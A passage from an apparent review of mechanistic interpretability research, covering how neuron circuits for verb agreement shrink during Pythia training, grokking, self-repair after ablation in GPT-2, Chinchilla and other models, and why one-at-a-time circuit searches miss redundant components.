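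The test had 192 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. A model passed a pair only if it preferred the right verb in both sentences. Up to step 512, no model passed even 2 per cent of the pairs. By step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, the ten 410M models had a median accuracy of 96.9 per cent. By the end, this had fallen to 91.7 per cent, while the median margin had barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39 nats. In Pythia-1B, accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent while the margin rose from 3.21 to 3.48 nats. The errors at the end involved sentences with a second noun that differed in number from the subject.

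To count the neurons involved, Yao and colleagues used two measures. Let G be the margin on a sentence, and G′ the margin between the same two verbs on its partner with the opposite number. For a set of neurons,

necessity = (G − G after mean ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after patching from the partner) / (G − G′)

They ranked every MLP neuron by its activation at the subject noun and a gradient, using an attribution method called RelP. They then defined k50 as the smallest k for which the k top-ranked neurons reach at least 50 per cent on both measures. To save computation they tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are estimates:

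| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410M, seed 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
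| 410M, seed 6 | 569 | 198 | 109 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 410M, seed 7 | 473 | 90 | 29 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 410M, seed 8 | 467 | 114 | 42 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

Across the ten 410M models, the median count fell from about 470 neurons to about 20, with most of the fall before step 18,000. In seeds 2 and 9 and in the 1B model, the count later rose again but stayed far below its starting value. Thresholds of 30 and 70 per cent gave broadly similar results, except that the 70 per cent count for Pythia-1B rose at the end.

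Most neurons in the later sets were already in the earlier ones. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of those 21 were still in the set at the end of training. Training seems to have strengthened a few neurons that already supported agreement, relative to the others, rather than building a new mechanism from different neurons.

Seeds 3 and 4 are exceptions. Both had loss spikes, sudden rises in the training loss, and their neuron counts jumped at the same time, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Seed 3 kept its accuracy on agreement, and its count had dropped back to 30 by the end, but none of those 30 were among the 12 neurons from step 50,000. Seed 4 lost much of its ability and relearned it, but ended with 255 neurons, only one of them from the previous 35. A network can therefore lose its small set of neurons and rebuild the behaviour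 with others, and in seed 3 the new set also became small.

The most important attention heads also changed during training. At step 2,000, two heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B carried most of the information about number from the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. Its score, the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, reached 67 per cent by the end of training, while the score of the head that led at step 2,000 fell from 49 to 4 per cent. Neurons that had worked with the old head came to work with the new one. In the 410M models, the leading head had changed by the end in six of ten seeds, and no seed kept the same top three heads.

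For the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues assembled a much smaller circuit, partly by hand. It contains ten neurons that respond to plural subjects, the leading attention head, and eight neurons that raise or lower the logits of verb forms. Ablating these 19 components removed 78 per cent of the margin, and patching them moved it 83 per cent of the way to the opposite answer. Five of the eight verb-form neurons favour the wrong verb, and ablating them raised the margin by about 25 per cent. The circuit also worked for other sentence structures and for new nouns and verbs, but patching it had only about half the usual effect when an adverb came just before the verb.

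k50 could fall partly because the ranking improves. If attribution identifies the important neurons less accurately early in training, more neurons are needed to reach 50 per cent. A separate check makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. At step 2,000, the 1,024 top-ranked neurons across all positions, together with the heads, already had 89 per cent necessity. The top 16 supplied 12 per cent of what the 1,024 neurons added to the heads alone at that step, while the top 16 at the end of training supplied 52 per cent.

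We also can't infer much about any one neuron from the counts. If effects roughly add, when 555 neurons together supply half the margin, each supplies less than 0.1 per cent of it on average, and when 31 neurons supply half, each supplies about 1.6 per cent. Most of the neurons that dropped out of the set probably never had a large effect alone. Yao and colleagues measured only agreement, so these neurons may have become more important for something else.

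### Grokking: one solution replaces another

Some small networks memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 at 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers. It eventually represented each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies and combined them with trigonometric identities to find the sum.

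Knowing this method, they could follow the two solutions separately. At each stage of training they measured the loss with the five frequencies removed from the logits, and again with everything except those frequencies removed. They found three phases:

1. Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400. The network learns the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
2. Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The general method grows and takes over the training pairs, but the network still fails on new ones.
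3. Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removes the memorising parts, and performance on new pairs suddenly improves.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases, with some overlap, in networks trained on operations from group theory. In the addition experiments, grokking did not occur without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

Varma and colleagues explain why a general method replaces memorisation by comparing their efficiency, meaning the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given amount of weight. Memorising more examples takes more weight, but a general method needs no extra weight to handle them. Above some critical number of training examples, the general method is more efficient, and weight decay shifts weight towards it. They correctly predicted that a network that had grokked would return to memorising if it continued training on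 a much smaller dataset. Near the critical size, some networks ended up with partial accuracy on new examples, 83 per cent in one case, as expected if both solutions remain.

Their weight-penalty formula also predicts when the weaker solution survives. Suppose memorising needs twice as much weight as the general method to produce the same output. The mixture with the lowest penalty then gives the memorising circuit 20 per cent of the output in a network with one layer of weights, and none in a network with two.

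The same argument might apply to agreement in Pythia. Each neuron has its own input and output weights, so weight decay would favour neurons that produce the same output with less weight. Yao and colleagues noted the resemblance to grokking but did not test this or any other cause. In Pythia, though, accuracy was high before the neuron count fell, and the later neurons came mostly from the earlier set, whereas the addition network replaced memorisation with a different method.

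Cleanup in the addition network was not quite complete. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside the five frequencies from the logits, the already tiny loss fell by 70 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that such harmful remnants may be present because training has not fully converged. Of the network's 512 MLP neurons, 433 each computed mostly with a single frequency, an average of about 87 neurons per frequency. A network can therefore concentrate a computation into a few features while spreading each feature over many neurons.

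Doshi and colleagues looked at what happens to the memorising neurons themselves. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition with some wrong answers in the training data, which a network can only memorise. Neurons that take part in the general method have periodic weights, so a score for periodicity can separate them from the rest. For a weight vector whose Fourier transform has entries uⱼ, the score is

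Σ|uⱼ|⁴ / (Σ|uⱼ|²)²

The score is close to 1 if one frequency dominates and close to 0 if many contribute equally. Without regularisation, the neurons split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. Removing the low-scoring neurons reduced accuracy on the wrong answers but left accuracy on new pairs high. Removing the high-scoring neurons had the opposite effect.

With enough weight decay or dropout, almost all neurons ended up periodic. Because the number of neurons is fixed, those that would otherwise have been used for memorisation must have become part of the general solution. With batch normalisation, the low-scoring neurons remained after training, but the network had learned small gains for them. They had recognisable properties but reduced influence, as one would expect if they were left over from earlier in training.

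Evidence from larger networks is more limited. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks, and *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) cites reports of it in large transformers.

### Are low-effect neurons leftovers?

A neuron that has little effect at the end of training may be left over from an earlier solution. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Class selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last layers.

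Ranadive and colleagues removed channels at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In most of the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. The damage from removing random channels hardly changed over training. They conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are vestiges of early training. However, the trend was weak in one of the three groups of layers, and removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage.

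They also trained networks with a strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. The penalty lowered final accuracy considerably when applied from the start, but made little difference when applied from the end of the first epoch or any of the next four. Selectivity seems to help only at the very beginning. But a strong penalty might also disrupt learning in other ways while the weights are still random, and strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also did harm.

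These experiments compare groups of neurons, and the most selective channels in epoch 2 may not be the most selective in epoch 90. The results therefore do not show that particular neurons were important and then lost their role. The Pythia results do not show this either. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the early, widely spread circuit serves as a scaffold for the later one.

Weight decay limits how long an unused neuron can keep large weights. A weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. In the addition network, η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so such a weight would lose 99 per cent of its size over the 4,600 steps of cleanup. A low-effect neuron that still has large weights after cleanup is therefore probably still receiving gradients. With weaker decay or a shorter run, an unused neuron's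 weights could keep most of their size.

Neurons can also take on new roles. Oskin found that units able to compute "A and not B" developed the structure to do so just as a network grokked a reasoning task, but lost much of that structure when the network trained on ordinary text.

To find out whether a neuron is a leftover, researchers would have to follow it between checkpoints and remove it both alone and with similar neurons:

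| History of a neuron with a small effect at the end | Effect of removing it earlier | Direction of its weights since then | Effect of removing it with similar neurons at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover of an earlier solution | Large | Mostly unchanged | Small |
| Never used for the behaviour | Small | Either | Small |
| Reused for something else | Large | Changed | Small on this behaviour, larger on another |
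| One of many that share the function | Small or large | Either | Large |
| Still active, but now has a backup | Large | Mostly unchanged | Large |

The Pythia checkpoints would allow such a test. In seed 0, the set contained 766 neurons at step 2,000, and more than 700 of them had left it by step 18,000. Researchers could ablate the neurons that left, at both steps and at the end of training, and measure the effect on agreement and on ordinary text. They would have to ablate the neurons in groups as well as singly, because most of them probably had small individual effects even at step 2,000.

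## What happens in the rest of the network when a component is removed

When a researcher removes a component, later layers receive different inputs and may compensate for part of the loss, which is the self-repair introduced earlier. This can happen because another component takes over the removed component's function, or because a component that was opposing the removed one now has a weaker opposing effect. How much of self-repair each explains is still unresolved.

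### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right answer, with everything else in the network held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when a researcher removes the component and lets the later layers recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the two:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

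Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. If nothing else responded, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This is a net figure, because removing a head can also cut off information that later components use. When that happens, the logit falls further and the figure understates the repair.

### Name movers and the heads that respond to them

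Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2 small, in the indirect-object task with Mary and John. The three name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while two "negative heads", L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, lower the logit of "Mary".

As we saw earlier, removing all three name movers barely lowers the margin. To find out where the repair comes from, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, measured how much each later head contributed to the margin before and after the removal. If head c contributes x before and y after, its share of the repair is

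share of c = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

A head whose contribution to the margin rises from −1 to −0.4 counts as much as one whose contribution rises from 0 to 0.6, since both changes add 0.6 to the margin.

The two negative heads supplied 39 per cent of the repair by pushing against "Mary" less than before. Several other heads that had contributed little in the intact model now raised the margin. McDougall and colleagues conclude that these backup heads work by a different mechanism from the negative heads.

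### Copy suppression

The behaviour of L10H7 makes more sense on ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", it works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text, "love", will come next.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and they found evidence for it in the head's weights. For 85 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. For 96 per cent, the weights give the token the highest attention score when the model is predicting it.

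They also tested a restricted version of the head that could only lower the logits of earlier tokens the model was already predicting. They compared the restricted head with complete removal, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities move from those of the intact model:

effect kept = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head) / (divergence with the head removed)

On web text like GPT-2's training data, the restricted head kept 76.9 per cent of the effect. Copy suppression therefore accounts for most of what this head does, and it improves the model's predictions on average. Copy suppression hurts predictions in the indirect-object task only because the copied name is the correct answer.

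Copy suppression also explains why the head takes part in self-repair. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 attends to and suppresses "Mary" less, without any part of the network having to detect that a component is missing.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

*The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. The experimenters used 1,209 prompts, each calling for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token before and after each ablation.

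For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It had been expected to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the model's first choice, and after the removal they lowered it less. When layers in the middle of the network were removed, these two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

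The source of the repair depended on the depth of the removed layer. When an early layer was removed, changes in later attention layers contributed more. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the repair came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less than before. Repair was also most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the lost direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance.

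Self-repair does not require dropout, because it occurs in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggested dropout as a possible cause, since it trains a network to cope with missing parts, and dropout could still strengthen the effect in GPT-2.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

The indirect-object and factual prompts cover a narrow range of text, so Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual attention heads on general text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and several other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head raised the correct token's logit.

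Some of the repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. (Some models use a close variant, RMSNorm, which has the same effect here.) Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If the head's direct effect was d and removal takes all of it away, then

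new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − d)

If the logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head gives a new logit of 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. If the direct effect is 0.2, the new logit is 1.02 × (15 − 0.2) ≈ 15.10, so removing the head raises the logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The residual stream shrank in 91 per cent of these cases with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on such tokens. They treat this figure as rough because self-repair varies so much that they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100.

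LayerNorm also comes after the last MLP layer, so it could slightly reduce the effects measured there in Pythia-410M, even though no later head or MLP can compensate.

A second source of repair is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

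They found neurons like this in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M by removing a head just before it. On each of the tokens with the most repair, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative after the removal. For one head in Llama-7B, the top neuron alone, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested.

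Picking the top neuron on each token is bound to find large changes. Many other neurons changed slightly, in directions that partly cancelled out. The top neurons also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

Deleting a component compares only two states of the network. If another component contributes more afterwards, the comparison does not show whether that component switched on at some point or responded gradually. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore varies the strength of a signal in steps.

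In the experiments, four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The main tests used only pairs that the model classified correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The margin was the average logit of the words for the right verdict ("true" or "false" in several spellings) minus the average logit of the words for the wrong verdict.

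Each model had a core of one or two MLP neurons that strongly supported the right verdict. Giving these neurons the activations they had on the partner statement removed 52.7 per cent of the margin in Llama, 53.9 in Gemma, 54.9 in Qwen and 56.6 in Mistral. This swap adds evidence for the wrong verdict as well as removing evidence for the right one, so if the response is linear, setting the neurons to a neutral value would remove only about half as much.

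To define the dose, let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement, m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner, and v the value the experimenter inserts. Then

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its own activation, 0 when it takes the midpoint of its own and its partner's activations, and −1 when it takes the partner's activation. Any ablation of a core neuron has a dose, but the experimenter usually does not choose it. If the neuron's activation is 4 and its partner's is −2, the midpoint is 1 and zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 1)/(4 − 1) = −1/3. If the partner's activation is 2 instead, the midpoint is 3 and zero ablation gives a dose of −3, far beyond the −1 that the partner's activation would give.

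At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later units contributed to the margin. To do this they gave a unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose there, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1 the results fell close to a straight line:

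E(dose) = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and the gain is the amount by which the contribution changes per unit of dose. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral, own is −0.393 and the gain is −0.398:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution given by the line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791 |
| 0 | Neutral | −0.393 |
| −1 | Partner's activation | −0.393 + 0.398 = +0.005 |

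The neuron's measured contributions were −0.77 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones with the core intact, and +0.02 and +0.05 with the partner's activation. In the neutral state, the neuron still opposes the verdict but less than when the core is intact, so its contribution rises by about 0.4. An experimenter who compared only the intact and neutral states might conclude from this rise that the neuron had begun to compensate.

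Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. They tested 81 units that come after the core, of which 54 were MLP neurons and the rest were directions in attention heads or MLP layers. Of the 68 units whose gain was reliably different from zero, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

They then measured doses of +½ and −½, which they had not used to fit the lines. The lines' predictions were off by a median of 9 per cent of each unit's range and explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted these points better, so the true responses are slightly curved. Beyond a dose of −1, the line often predicts poorly. For the Mistral neuron, it predicts +2.39 at a dose of −7, but the measured values were +1.44 and +1.73.

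The weights partly predict the strength of the coupling. Units whose read weights aligned more closely with the core's write weights tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The alignment does not predict the sign of the gain. It also correlates about equally well with how much the unit contributes in the intact model, so it may not be a specific measure of the gain.

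The counterweights restore very different amounts in different models. In Gemma, with the core at a dose of −1, a single neuron restored 17 per cent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 per cent on false ones. In Llama, the strongest counterweight supplied less than 2 per cent of the margin that remained on true statements.

These results come from one task, measured at one token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units because their write weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore applies to this selection and may differ in the network as a whole.

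### Do backups switch on, or do opponents relax?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the release of opposition that already exists in the intact model, while McDougall and colleagues describe backup heads as a separate mechanism. It is hard to choose between the two accounts because they predict some of the same measurements. Suppose that component A contributes 1 to the margin, and that B either opposes A or acts as its backup:

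| | B opposes A | B is a backup for A |
|---|---|---|
| B's contribution with A present | −0.7 | 0 |
| B's contribution with A removed | 0 | 0.7 |
| Drop in margin from removing A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drop from removing B | −0.7 | 0 |
| Drop from removing both | 0.3 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = +0.7 | 1 − 0.3 − 0 = +0.7 |

Removing A can have the same effect whether B is a dormant backup for A or an opponent that lowers the margin. The interaction between A and B can also be the same, so a positive interaction doesn't prove that one component can do the other's job. Removing B alone distinguishes the two cases, because it raises the margin if B is an opponent and changes nothing if B is a dormant backup.

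Freezing B at its original activation while removing A does not distinguish the two cases either, because the margin falls by 1 in both. Gong and colleagues ran this kind of test in GPT-2 small, on heads found by conditional co-ablation, a method that searches for backups. The margin fell sharply, which shows that the repair passes through those heads, but the test does not show whether the heads had opposed the name movers beforehand.

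Ahmad and colleagues applied their dose method to the same circuit. They varied two of the three name movers and tested the ten later heads in the published circuit. Seven followed the straight-line law, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had by far the strongest negative gain, at −0.886. Five of the seven were documented backup heads, with gains between −0.018 and −0.127.

A head with a negative gain contributes more as the signal weakens, but it doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. In Mistral, for example, one neuron has an own value of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093. Averaged over true and false statements, its fitted contribution is +0.002 with the core intact, +0.095 with the core neutral and +0.188 with the partner's activation. The neuron responds gradually and never switches on, although its near-zero average with the core intact makes it look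 like a dormant backup.

So the results support a standing, gradual response more strongly than they support standing opposition, though there is good evidence of both for L10H7. The backup heads gained less, which is compatible with their contributing almost nothing in the intact model and more as the name movers weaken. Three of the ten heads did not follow the law. Two showed no measurable response, and L11H10's response was curved but became nearly straight once the experimenters controlled L10H7 as well. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components, in these or other models, may be inactive until an ablation triggers them.

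Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis that would explain why backup is gradual: the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects some of the remaining error. If an early head that copies "Mary" is removed, later heads have more left to correct, so they do more. Two findings support this. The backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, and they begin to do so in the indirect-object task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda's informal observations suggest that later layers do not compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

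The dose method may also help explain why self-repair looks so noisy. When a researcher resamples a core neuron's activation from an equal mix of true and false statements, about half the draws come from statements with the same verdict as the original. These give a dose near +1, which changes little. The other half give a dose near −1, which reverses the signal. The average dose is therefore near zero, although almost no single draw is. Ordinary text has no such pair of opposite cases, so this may explain only part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found in it.

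### Two estimates of LayerNorm's share

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling explains at most 4.5 per cent of the change in a unit's contribution. The two figures measure different things, so both could be right.

Ahmad and colleagues examined one counterweight in each of three models, on 50 pairs of statements. If the only change is that the final rescaling multiplies every contribution by a factor g, a unit's contribution changes by

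(g − 1) × original contribution

LayerNorm's rescaling can enlarge or shrink a contribution but can't change its sign. The three counterweights switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, so LayerNorm can't be the main reason they changed. But the calculation leaves out how much rescaling raises the rest of the logit, and that increase produces most of the repair in Rushing and Nanda's account.

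The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas the swap replaces one activation with another and can increase the norm. Ahmad and colleagues say their estimate does not apply to deletion.

How much rescaling repairs also depends on what the researcher measures. In the earlier example, where a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, rescaling by 1.02 restored 0.29 of the 0.5 lost by removing the head. Suppose the researcher instead measures the margin between the right and wrong answers' logits, which is 3, and the head contributes 0.5 to the right answer and nothing to the wrong one. Removing the head lowers the margin to 2.5, and rescaling raises it to 1.02 × 2.5 = 2.55, which restores only 0.05. Rescaling multiplies whatever is measured, so it adds much less to a small margin than to a large logit.

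### How active components cancel

Opposition between components is common well beyond the heads and neurons in these studies. Oskin split the logit of a model's predicted token into the direct contributions of every neuron and every attention channel. In a model built like GPT-2 small, the negative contributions added up to about 20 times the net result, so the positive ones added up to about 21 times. The median for the negative contributions across eighteen models, mentioned earlier, was 7 times the net result.

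The number of components that seem to matter therefore depends on how they are counted. Starting with the largest positive contributions, Oskin needed a median of 53 components to reach 90 per cent of the net total. When the signs of the contributions were ignored, reaching 90 per cent of the total took 23,971 of the model's 46,080 components. Most of these components are active and write to the output, but their contributions nearly cancel.

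If components' contributions simply add up, as in the earlier example of a plain sum, removing one changes the output by the amount it contributed, even if other components cancel it. To test whether contributions do add up this way, Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to the prediction. The logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of what they had contributed, so the rest of the network made up for about half of the loss. Some of this compensation probably comes from LayerNorm, because Oskin measured the logit and not the margin.

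Few of the negative contributions seem to come from components dedicated to suppressing one particular word. Oskin compared pairs of contexts that ended in the same four tokens but led to different predictions. In at least 95 per cent of pairs, the word that lost in one context still received a positive net contribution there, but a smaller one than the winning word. Removing eight of the components with the most negative contributions to the losing word made the model predict it in only 8 to 26 per cent of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same would happen with any other word. L10H7 does suppress particular words, but only those the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text.

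A neuron's effects along different paths to the output can also cancel out. Suppose a neuron has no direct effect on the answer but feeds two later heads, one of which raises the margin by 1 in response while the other lowers it by 1. The neuron's total effect is then 0, although both heads depend on it. A researcher can detect this by holding one head at its original activation while removing the neuron. The margin falls by 1 if only the first head is free to respond, and rises by 1 if only the second is.

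## Why testing one component at a time misses parts of a circuit

Most automated searches for circuits measure or estimate the effect of removing one component while leaving the rest of the model intact. Components that duplicate or back up one another have little effect in such a test, so the search leaves some of them out. Searches that rely on gradients can also miss components with large effects. Several corrections recover some of the components that searches miss, but each works only for certain kinds of redundancy.

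### How automated searches rank components

A circuit search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers. An edge from one component to another means the second takes the first's output as input. The researcher supplies clean prompts, on which the model shows the behaviour, and corrupted prompts, which are nearly identical but require a different answer. Chen and colleagues divide the common methods into three groups and test one from each: ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning.

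ACDC (automated circuit discovery) tests the edges in turn:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt with every edge intact.
2. Starting at the output and working backwards, replace the value that passes along one edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If this moves the output further from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
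4. Move to the next edge. The edges that are still clean at the end form the circuit.

Each test requires another run of the model, so testing small components takes a lot of compute because there are so many of them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the example of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On a 1,024-token prompt, it has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, one for each neuron at each token.

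Attribution patching, the gradient method described earlier, avoids the separate runs. With a clean and a corrupted prompt, its formula is:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · ∂L/∂(activation)

where L is the measure of the output on the clean prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same formula to edges, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Edge Pruning instead gives each edge an adjustable mask and trains the masks to reproduce the model's output with as few edges as possible.

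### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller takes two terms from the philosophy of causation to describe what these searches miss. In overdetermination, two causes act at the same time and each would be enough on its own:

```
A₁ ──→ B ──→ output
       ↑
       A₂
```

Suppose components A₁ and A₂ both activate B, whose output levels off once its input is large enough. If either one alone brings B close to its maximum, removing just one barely lowers B's output. This can happen even when A₁ and A₂ detect different things. In Mueller's example, A₁ detects geographical terms, A₂ detects political terms, and B predicts the names of countries. When a prompt contains both kinds of term, removing only A₁ or only A₂ has little effect. Their effects would show up on prompts that contain only one kind, which is one reason Mueller recommends searching for circuits on varied inputs.

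In preemption, one cause produces the effect and also prevents the other from contributing:

```
A₁ ─────→ output
 │          ↑
 └─blocks─→ A₂
```

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small fit this pattern. Mueller writes that removing components one at a time would reveal A₁ but not A₂. That is true only if A₂ replaces A₁ imperfectly, because a perfect replacement would hide A₁ as well. The backup name movers are close to perfect replacements, since removing all three name movers barely lowers the margin.

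As of Mueller's 2024 paper, researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Removing every combination of components would reveal both, but there are far too many to test. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and its neurons form about 680 million pairs. Preemption is easier to find because researchers can remove the components they already know and see whether others start to have an effect.

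A search can also miss components that affect the circuit's intermediate steps but not its output. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, component A can strongly affect component B, and B can strongly affect the output, even if A has no effect on the output.

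Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

### What a search reports for each kind of gate

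Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer to see how each method handles the AND, OR and ADDER gates introduced earlier. It has two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, which output 1 when intact and 0 when removed. With x as the sum of the two heads' outputs, the network's output is:

- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: ReLU(x), with A₂'s output raised from 1 to 1.5

They ran each search in two directions, noising the clean run and denoising the corrupted one. The table shows how many of the two heads each search found:

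| Starting point | Method | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | ACDC | Both | One | Both |
| Clean run | EAP | Both | Neither | Both |
| Clean run | Edge Pruning | Both | One | Both |
| Corrupted run | ACDC | One | Both | Both |
| Corrupted run | EAP | Neither | Both | Both |
| Corrupted run | Edge Pruning | One | Both | Both |

If ACDC starts from the clean run of the OR gate and corrupts A₁ first, the output stays at 1 because A₂ is intact, so ACDC discards A₁. Corrupting A₂ then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead. In Edge Pruning, the starting values of the masks determine which head is kept.

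EAP finds neither head because it estimates each effect with everything else intact. At x = 2, the OR function is flat, so the gradient is 0 for both heads. In the corrupted run, x is 0 and the function has a slope of 1, so both heads receive a high score. The AND function is flat at x = 0 instead, so its results are reversed.

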